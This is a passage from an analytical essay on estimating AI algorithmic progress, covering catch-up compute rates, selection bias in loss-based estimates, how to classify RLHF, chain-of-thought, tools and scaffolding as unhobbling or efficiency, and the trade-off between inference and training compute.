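A critic objected that the results rested on inefficient models. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are each the starting point of a line, and many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If so, the steep fall in compute that follows shows other developers matching an unusually wasteful model, and is weak evidence of how fast the best methods improve. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a reduction too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

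Scher replied by rerunning the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. He also removed the frontier models one at a time and found that Llama 3.1-405B was not the most influential model on the one line it belonged to. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that the drop in the average was large for so small a change. The median looks like the better summary, since a few extreme slopes can't move it much.

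Other objections remained unresolved after this exchange. Later models may have had more practice on the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. The critic also argued that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total compute a capability requires, because reasoning models shift some of it to inference. Scher regarded reasoning as real algorithmic progress, much like the transformer, though he accepted that trading inference compute for training compute might make the comparison unfair. They ended with similar predictions. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach 65 points on the index, and the critic predicted about a 13-fold fall. Both thought that an estimate of a 3-fold fall per year was too low.

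Errors in the compute figures also bias this method's estimates upwards. If someone underestimates a model's compute, the model can look like a new record and make the line steeper, whereas an overestimate usually keeps a model off the line. An early version of Scher's analysis produced an estimate of about 200 times a year because of a few mistaken figures.

Scher calls his rate "catch-up" progress. It measures how little compute developers need to repeat what others have already done, often with help from the earlier model's outputs. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on how much further better algorithms will push the best models, which is closer to scaling the old method up than to scaling the new one down. Catch-up could be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on data from the leader.

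### Post-training gains without post-training compute

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Interval | Post-training and thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | Excluded |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× | Included in performance |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | Included in performance |
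| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× | Included in performance |

If benchmark scores include post-training and loss doesn't, then subtracting the loss-based rate from a benchmark-based rate should leave the contribution of post-training and thinking time. The loss-based rate is 0.43 OOMs a year. Subtracting it leaves about 0.1 OOMs a year with the time-horizon estimate, 0.35 with the combined benchmarks, and 0.8 or 1.3 with the catch-up estimate. These differences can't be used to measure unhobbling, because they vary more than tenfold and the estimates cover different periods. The loss-based study ends in 2023, about when most of the data for the others begins, so faster progress in pre-training since then would also increase the differences.

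The benchmark estimates also capture post-training only partly, because a model's scores reflect all its training, but its reported compute usually covers only pre-training. The estimates can therefore count unreported compute as algorithmic progress. Suppose two models each have a reported training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the older method would need 10²⁵ FLOP to match the newer model. The efficiency gain looks tenfold. But if the newer model also received 10²⁴ FLOP of unreported reasoning training, its total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is fivefold.

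Scher thought that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his data, which would make this error small, though he named Grok 4 as an exception. The analysis also omits some leading models because their developers have published too little for anyone to estimate training compute reliably, and these omissions may matter more. One omitted model, OpenAI's o1, reached Grok 3's level of performance earlier and may well have used less compute. If o1 had been included, Grok 3 might not have started a line, and the line for that level of performance would probably have been less steep.

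Distillation creates a similar gap. The compute figure for a distilled model normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a reduction available only to someone who already has BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. Including them lowered the main estimate from sixfold to fivefold a year, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the high rate. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also be distilled.

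Estimating a separate rate for post-training would require records of how much compute developers put into it and how performance changed as a result. Epoch AI found too little public data to work out a trend. The only yearly rate it lists is Anthropic's figure of 3 times, which the company called an informal estimate and did not explain.

### Selection bias

Better compute figures would not remove another problem, which Parker Whitfill, the lead author of the time-horizon study, raised in August 2025. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, starts from an assumption in the loss-based study. Its equation makes the quality of algorithms depend only on the date, so that every developer in a given year has equally good ones. In reality some are ahead of the others. Looking only at the data half of the equation and taking logarithms, we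 get:

log *L* = log *v* − *β* log *D* − *d* (*Y* − *Y*₀) − *βε*

Here *ε* is a developer's advantage over the average methods of that year. Researchers can't observe it, so they leave it out of the equation they fit. But developers run small experiments to see how good their methods are before deciding how much data, *D*, to train on. Because *D* depends on *ε* and the fitted equation omits *ε*, the estimate of *β* includes some of the effect of good or bad methods.

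The direction of the error depends on how developers choose how much data to use. If those with the best methods also use the most data, data looks more effective than it is, so the estimate of *β* is too high and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, *d*/*β*, is too low. But a developer with better methods might be able to lead the market with a modest training run, while a rival with worse methods has to make up the difference with more data. In that case, the estimate of *β* is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

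Whitfill suspected the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed put *β* at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, and if *d* were right, the loss-based study would overstate the growth rate of data efficiency about ninefold. Correcting it would lower the rate from 0.90 to 0.10 a year, and the yearly gain from about 2.5 times to 1.1 times.

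That is an extreme case. Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first pass and noted that the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that most of their models fall in a size range where the data can't easily distinguish a high value from a low one. Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the real dates and dataset sizes from their study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. A moderate correlation could therefore make the growth rate look about a third or twice its true value, although these numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers to differ.

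Anson Ho, first author of the loss-based study, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. The argument applies to almost any estimate from the historical record. Estimating *k* from models of a single Llama generation avoids part of the problem, because they share the same methods, but it assumes that compute helps every other developer as much as it helped Meta. Experiments can avoid the problem by varying compute and algorithms independently, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale.

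### Estimates from 2026

Researchers published few new measurements in 2026. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, shows no new estimate of the overall rate between February and September. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier estimates to produce the most recent figure, a growth rate of 0.92 a year. This is equivalent to multiplying efficiency by about 2.5 each year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

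Tadepalli pooled the loss-based estimate, an estimate for image classification, part of Gundlach and colleagues' results, and an estimate based on the price of running models, with growth rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The pool excludes all three benchmark-based estimates of training efficiency, which partly explains why the result is so close to the loss-based estimate. The model also defines efficiency more broadly than most of this literature does. Doing the same task better with the same compute counts as greater efficiency, so a technique that Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling can fall under efficiency by definition.

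The price-based estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the cost of running a benchmark at a given level of performance. For frontier models, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The paper then compared only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and factored out falling hardware prices. This left an improvement of about 3 times a year from algorithms. Post-training contributes to this figure, as it does to every benchmark-based estimate. But a model that reasons at length writes more tokens and costs more to run, so the price-based estimate includes both the performance gained from longer reasoning and its added cost, while training-based estimates include only the performance gain.

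Forecasters still have to choose among these estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the estimate of 6 times a year, which includes post-training, but uses 3 for its own projection. The lower figure matches the loss-based rate, which leaves out post-training. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for growing investment gives about 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold growth in effective compute each year. Using 6 instead would give about 22.

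## Sorting RLHF, chain-of-thought, tools, scaffolding and data

A forecaster who uses 3 times a year instead of 6 has in effect excluded post-training from efficiency. That decision requires a rule for sorting techniques. Writers on AI progress use at least five such rules, often without stating them, and most of the techniques on Aschenbrenner's list fall into different categories depending on the rule.

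### Five rules

Each rule can take the form of a question, where "yes" counts towards unhobbling and "no" towards efficiency:

1. Timing: do developers apply the technique after pre-training?
2. Cost: does it need only a small fraction of the compute used for pre-training?
3. Loss: does it leave the base model's prediction loss unchanged?
4. Inference: does it add inference compute?
5. Elicitation: does it draw out an ability that the base model already has?

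Davidson and colleagues define post-training enhancements by timing. Aschenbrenner's definition in *Situational Awareness* combines timing, cost and elicitation, but he doesn't say how to classify a technique that meets only one or two of these criteria.

The timing rule is the easiest to check, but pre-training no longer has a clear end. Nathan Lambert's 2025 Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts "mid-training" as post-training, including the high-quality web data that developers add near the end of pre-training. The cost rule needs a cut-off. Most techniques in the 2023 survey stayed under 1% and Minerva took 10%, and any cut-off between those figures is arbitrary.

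The loss rule helps forecasters avoid double counting. A loss-based efficiency estimate already includes anything that lowers loss, so a forecaster who uses one can safely add only the gains from techniques that leave loss unchanged. The argument for the inference rule is that an efficiency gain should save compute, whereas some techniques increase the compute needed for every answer. Elicitation is closest to what Aschenbrenner means by unhobbling, but it is the hardest to check. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call a gain elicitation if it makes the model more reliable at something it could already produce within a practical budget, and creation if it expands the set of things the model can produce.

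The table applies all five rules to seven techniques. The costs are Davidson and colleagues' estimates for early examples.

| Technique | After pre-training? | Small training cost? | Loss unchanged? | More inference compute? | Existing ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes (0.3%) | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Prompted chain-of-thought | Yes | Yes (none) | Yes | Yes (up to 10×) | Yes |
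| Tool use | Yes | Yes (0.01–0.1%) | Usually, but not with retrieval | Little, apart from the tool itself | Partly |
| Scaffolding | Yes | Yes (none) | Yes | Yes (80–100×) | Unclear |
| Longer context windows | Partly | Depends on the method | No | Yes, for long inputs | Partly |
| Curated data | Either | Depends on the stage (10% for Minerva) | Nearly | No | Often not |
| Distillation | Either | Only if the teacher is free (2.5%) | Yes, if after pre-training | No | Often not |

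### Where the rules disagree

Only prompted chain-of-thought counts as unhobbling under every rule. RLHF fails the inference rule, which defines unhobbling as spending more compute at inference, because an InstructGPT answer takes about as much compute as a GPT-3 answer of the same length. Anyone who uses that rule would have to classify RLHF, the first item on Aschenbrenner's list, as algorithmic efficiency.

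Tool use is hard to classify under the loss and elicitation rules. RETRO adds text retrieval to an existing model, so that it can look up stored passages similar to the text it is predicting. According to Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to do this takes less than 3.3% of the pre-training compute and raises inference compute by less than 10%. On one collection of Wikipedia text, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval predicted better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it, for a CEG of 43. On two other datasets, retrieval made almost no difference. Under the loss rule, retrieval is therefore an efficiency gain, at least for some kinds of text. The elicitation rule is ambiguous because retrieval and web browsers supply facts that the model never learned, though it could already read and use such facts.

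Scaffolding satisfies every rule except perhaps elicitation. In Tree of Thoughts, for example, a model proposes and grades partial solutions to a puzzle, and a search program decides which to pursue. The model writes every step itself, which suggests it had the ability, but without the search program it might almost never complete the whole sequence.

Longer context windows get the most mixed result. Developers extend them partly by changing the architecture to use less memory, which they have to do before pre-training, and partly through a short extra stage of training. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an extension from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 fine-tuning steps. Aschenbrenner calls longer context "effectively a large compute efficiency gain" and supports this by comparing perplexity at different context lengths. By his definition,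 that would make it efficiency, not unhobbling.

He also mentions that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt. Kalamang is almost absent from the internet, so the model could hardly have known it beforehand, but it could already learn from reference books. The long context therefore created an ability if we mean translating Kalamang, but drew out an existing one if we mean learning from reference books.

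The classification of curated data depends on when developers use it. Minerva's cleaned scientific text counts as a post-training enhancement because Google used it for fine-tuning. If Google had put the same text into PaLM's pre-training, it would have counted as an efficiency gain under the timing rule, and Aschenbrenner does classify data improvements as efficiency. The model might learn much the same mathematics either way. The loss rule doesn't help much, because better data only slightly improves a model's predictions of a fixed set of texts, as Byrnes points out, even when it greatly improves the model's answers to exam questions.

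Distillation passes the rule on compute only if we ignore the compute used to train the teacher. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests after fine-tuning on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute. But by Davidson and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 took some 250 times as much compute to train as Orca, and a teacher that good was half of what made the method work. Developers also can't use this method to improve the largest models, which have no larger model to learn from.

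### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Lambert argues in Interconnects that post-training is mostly elicitation, meaning that it extracts and amplifies useful behaviours in the base model. His example is OLMoE, an open model he worked on. The first instruction-tuned version averaged 35 on the team's post-training evaluations and the second averaged 48, with most of pre-training unchanged. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, but the best teams gain more from aerodynamics and other changes during the season than from one chassis to the next.

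OLMoE shows that a much better model doesn't require a whole new pre-training run. It is weaker evidence that the gain came from elicitation, because Lambert counts mid-training as post-training, and some of the 13 points could come from new material the model saw near the end of pre-training.

Lambert's better argument is that models can improve with so little post-training data that they presumably had much of the skill already. Researchers once fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, with most of the improvement coming early, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since produced higher scores. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, but he thinks it safer to assume that the skill appeared in pre-training. That may be sensible for someone who trains models, but a forecaster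 who assumes it will class almost every post-training gain as unhobbling before looking at the evidence.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one may look identical before fine-tuning, because the model fails the test either way. In both cases, the score can then rise with more training data.

Li and Liu explain why even a very large gain can be elicitation. RLHF commonly rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving too far from the base model. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of giving answer *y*, *R*(*y*) the reward for that answer and *β* the strength of the penalty. The model that best balances reward and penalty has probabilities *q*(*y*) proportional to:

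*p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

Training multiplies the probabilities that the base model started with. Suppose the base model gives the wrong answer to a question 1,000 times as often as the right one, and the right answer earns one more point of reward. If *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model is then right about 22 times for every time it is wrong, so its accuracy rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Training has only reweighted answers that the base model could already give, so a right answer that started with a probability of zero would have stayed at zero.

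A language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. Post-training counts as elicitation when it makes the base model's routine behaviours more dependable. It also counts when it takes behaviours that are rare in the base model, but turn up if one samples enough answers, and makes them common.

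Some tasks require a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling won't get through. Rewarding success alone doesn't help much, because the model almost never succeeds. Training has to include search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps, and Li and Liu regard the result as closer to creation. Other behaviours are still out of reach unless developers supply new information or a different base model.

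The answer therefore depends on how many attempts the researcher samples. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of solving it in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A researcher who samples ten answers will probably conclude that later training created the ability, while one who samples 5,000 will conclude that the base model already had it. Li and Liu acknowledge this dependence and offer accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, but they don't give a unique way to measure it.

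*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the weights, all in compressed form, and its length measures how much information the model was missing.

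None of the three base models tested scored above 30% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. But reaching the best scores can take far more information. GSM8K scores for the base version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes.

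After post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of at most about 10,000 bits to get close to its best score, which rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training therefore made existing performance much easier to reach and raised the best score above what Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from the base model with any program they tried. Part of the effect may come from practice, since the developers included GSM8K training data in post-training. The program lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs might exist.

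Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be for an ability to count as already present, because they see no principled place to draw the line. Elicitation therefore needs a cut-off, as cost does. Aschenbrenner's own account is consistent with elicitation being a matter of degree. He wrote that a model with most of the raw abilities "just needs to learn a few extra skills" to work on long tasks.

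### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes avoids the question of elicitation by sorting techniques according to what they change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026, has five categories:

- The core learning algorithm includes the architecture and the optimisation procedure. Apart from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, Byrnes guesses that these improvements have added up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
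- Some innovations make long context windows practical. He thinks they are very important but has no figure for them.
- Optimisations fit the training process to particular hardware. They can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Data improvements include material written by paid experts, better filtering, synthetic data and distillation.
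- The remaining changes are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. They include RLHF, reasoning training, tools and multimodality, which means handling images or sound as well as text.

As a check, Byrnes applied the scheme to nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving. He suggested that the saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they don't confirm the scheme, but they show how costs can fall 600-fold with nothing attributed to RLHF, reasoning or tools.

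A commenter objected that RLHF and reasoning training belong with algorithmic efficiency. Both raise benchmark scores enough that a much smaller model with them can match a larger base model without them. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to downplay these techniques. He was asking whether they helped explain certain published rates of efficiency improvement. He thought they didn't, because Epoch AI had measured perplexity and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to be describing other things. The commenter answered that perplexity was no longer a suitable measure, now that developers were focusing more on reasoning than on scaling up pre-training.

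These techniques can have an efficiency value, as the commenter says. Raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, for example, and leaving such gains out would make progress look slower than it is on the tasks people care about. But Byrnes is right that the value doesn't describe the technique in general, since InstructGPT's gain was in the thousands on one measure and zero on many others.

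The commenter also weakens the case by saying that reasoning training enabled advanced mathematics and programming far beyond the reach of GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no base model of any size can do these tasks, the gain has no CEG, as with many agents. Multimodality has the same problem, because a model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph no matter how much text it trains on.

The two also disagreed about data. The commenter wanted to count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned Go from games against itself. The problems that people write for reasoning training would be useless without the training method, so it is hard to say whether the problems or the method caused more of the gain.

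The commenter argued that distillation gives small models a single boost, after which they improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes pointed out that this is enough to keep costs falling. A model of a fixed size gets better whenever its teacher does, so developers can reach the same quality with ever smaller models. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size.

### How techniques move between categories

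Even if everyone agreed on a rule, forecasters would have to keep re-sorting techniques, because developers train models to do what once required prompts or software. Chain-of-thought began as a way of writing prompts. Later in 2022, other researchers improved a model's scores by fine-tuning it on its own chains of reasoning, as Davidson and colleagues noted in their survey. OpenAI then used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way without the prompt.

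*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes the same change in agents. In a "pipeline" agent, a prompt or hand-built software controls how the model plans, uses tools and remembers, so the agent's action depends on both the model and the pipeline around it. In a "model-native" agent, the developers have trained these abilities into the weights, and the action depends on the model alone.

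| Ability | Prompts and hand-built software | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chain-of-thought prompts | OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Tool use | ReAct, a fixed loop of reasoning, action and observation | OpenAI's o3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Online research | Google's first Deep Research agent | OpenAI's Deep Research, a fine-tuned version of o3 |
| Short-term memory | Summaries of earlier conversation | Qwen-2.5-1M, with training on long synthetic texts |

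Tool use has gone from needing almost no training compute to needing a substantial training programme. ReAct prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and calling a tool, while outside software runs the loop. OpenAI's o3 learned during training when to call a tool and which one to use. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on a large synthetic collection of tool-use examples and then used several stages of reinforcement learning.

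Companies that build agents now expect to remove parts of their scaffolding. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which calls the software around a model an "agent harness", advises developers to consider what they can take out as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. A new model may not have this weakness, which would make the resets unnecessary.

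When training replaces a scaffold, the gain also moves from unhobbling to algorithmic efficiency in the accounts. Suppose an older model scores 40 without a scaffold and 60 with it. A newer model with the same reported training compute scores 60 without the scaffold and gains nothing from adding it, so the best score available to a user is still 60. A forecaster who measures unhobbling by the benefit of scaffolds would see it fall from 20 points to zero. One who compares the models without scaffolds would see a 20-point improvement at the same compute and record it as algorithmic efficiency.

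## Reasoning training and thinking time

Chain-of-thought began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it. OpenAI built o1 with a new training method, used extra training compute, and let the finished model write far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o did. The difference between the two models' scores is the joint effect of all three changes. A forecaster has to divide up the gain to count it as unhobbling, efficiency or compute, and developers publish little of the data this requires.

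### The gain measured in training compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the CEG of reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then used the curve to estimate the training compute that would match a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the training compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

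On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two mathematics benchmarks and other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results lay between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They thought reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to training compute. They also thought reasoning training was plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer on these benchmarks.

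The gain varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, had a CEG four times as high on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test, as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models beat their counterparts by more than 5 percentage points on most of Epoch AI's benchmarks, but showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Answers to mathematics problems are easier to check, and so easier to train on, but Ho and Berg doubted that this fully explained the differences. Several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers.

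Ho and Berg admit that parts of their method are "quite suspicious". They had to guess which base models OpenAI used for its reasoning models, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. They treated o3 as a descendant of GPT-4o but thought it very possible that it came from GPT-4.1, in which case some of the gain would come from better pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* supports their choice by reporting that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For Anthropic, they assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training.

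Some non-reasoning models have also learned from reasoning models, which makes a clean comparison impossible. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 reasoning model, partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests something similar may be true of Grok 3's non-reasoning version, because it did so well on a mathematics competition. If the "before" model already has some of the benefit of reasoning training, the estimated CEG is too low.

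The fitted curve ignores progress in pre-training, which biases the estimate in the same direction. Compute looks more effective than it is, as in the benchmark regressions that leave out the date, so a given rise in score converts into too little compute. Ho and Berg also note that very large CEGs describe training runs nobody could carry out, since there isn't enough text for a run many OOMs larger than Grok 4's.

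### Dividing the gain between training and thinking time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", using the same weights. Ho and Berg used this to separate the effect of training from that of thinking time. They divided the CEG with extended thinking by the CEG without it, and found that the two contributed roughly equally on a logarithmic scale. If the total CEG is 10, for example, training and thinking time each contribute a factor of about 3.2, or half an OOM.

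Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the half of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some benefit from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies the token count by another 10 to 20.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The older model's score fell slightly below this line. He counted that gap, measured at equal inference compute, as the benefit of training, and the rest of the rise, along the line, as the benefit of writing more tokens.

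| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's shares are in percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg divide a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), so the two results aren't directly comparable. A straight line also can't hold for scores up to 100% or down to 0%, which matters most for Mock AIME. Ord found that with a sigmoid, training would still have a much smaller share.

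Thinking time might have done little for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though. As Ord says, training taught Claude to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long productively. Neither analysis tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with outputs 30 times as long, so the 28-point gain on MATH may have depended on both the training and the extra tokens. Ord assigns the gain to inference because users pay for the extra tokens with every question, while the developer pays for the training once.

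Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection to Ord's view. A model writes more when it takes on a larger task, just as a person takes longer. Redwood Research therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. This distinction matters for agents, whose tasks have been getting longer, but matters little for the table above, where the questions stay the same.

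### How much inference compute replaces training compute

Ho and Berg's figures imply an exchange rate between inference and training compute. With a total CEG of 10, thinking time is worth half an OOM of training compute. It multiplies output tokens by 10 to 20, which is 1 to 1.3 OOMs of inference compute. Dividing by one half, we get:

1 OOM of training compute ≈ 2 to 2.6 OOMs of inference compute

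The rate is as uncertain as the CEG. If the total CEG were 100, thinking time would be worth one OOM and the rate would be 1 to 1.3. If the total CEG were 3, the rate would be about 4 to 5.5.

Aschenbrenner had no such data in June 2024, before o1, so he used a rate measured in the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, which searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. A larger tree takes more compute during play. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with 10 times more compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search, so 1 OOM of training compute replaced about 1.2 OOMs of inference compute.

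*Situational Awareness* applies this to language models. Aschenbrenner estimated that the models could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought, and that using millions would be like giving a person months instead of minutes to think. He wrote that if those 4 OOMs of extra inference followed the Hex rate, they might be equivalent to 3 OOMs of pre-training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the rate implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would be equivalent to only 1.5 to 2 OOMs. Even for Hex, 4 OOMs is an extrapolation, because Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, a range of 2.7 OOMs. Each network's play also levelled off as the search grew.

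Other estimates mostly fall between these two. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) gave a rule of thumb that a technique can save about 1 OOM of training or inference compute in exchange for "somewhat more than 1 OOM" of the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* adopts a simplified form of this rule. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on this work and on Jones, and estimates that 1 OOM of inference is worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training.

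*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured the rate on recent language models. The best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio of these token counts is about 14, or 1.2 OOMs, the same as for Hex. Models with less training compute are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token, so the rate would be lower if measured in operations.

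| Estimate | Task | Inference compute that replaces 1 OOM of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 1.2 OOMs |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Several techniques and domains | Somewhat more than 1 OOM |
| Forethought | General, from earlier studies | 1–2 OOMs |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | About 1.2 OOMs, in tokens |
| Implied by Ho and Berg | Science and mathematics | 2–2.6 OOMs |

Inference compute is unlikely to replace training compute at the same rate for every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, a coding benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On the easier tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. In every period, scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and past that point extra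 inference compute can't replace any training compute.

### From a small addition to a large share of training

Aschenbrenner observed that unhobbling often takes only a fraction of the compute used for pre-training, which was a fair description in 2024. Until then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had trained most language models with about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training.

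Compute for reasoning training grew much faster than training compute overall, which was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* takes that figure to refer to reasoning training alone. At that pace, reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as training compute overall.

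The absolute amounts are less certain. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning for R1, or 20% of the compute for pre-training, at a cost of around $1 million. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks with less than 0.01%, but it had first learned from reasoning examples written by o3-mini, and the figure excludes the compute used to train o3-mini.

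By July 2025, xAI was showing a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pre-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), from the coding company Cursor, reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning techniques could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the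 new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had. Compute's contribution to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is therefore negative, so efficiency and unhobbling have to account for more than the whole improvement.

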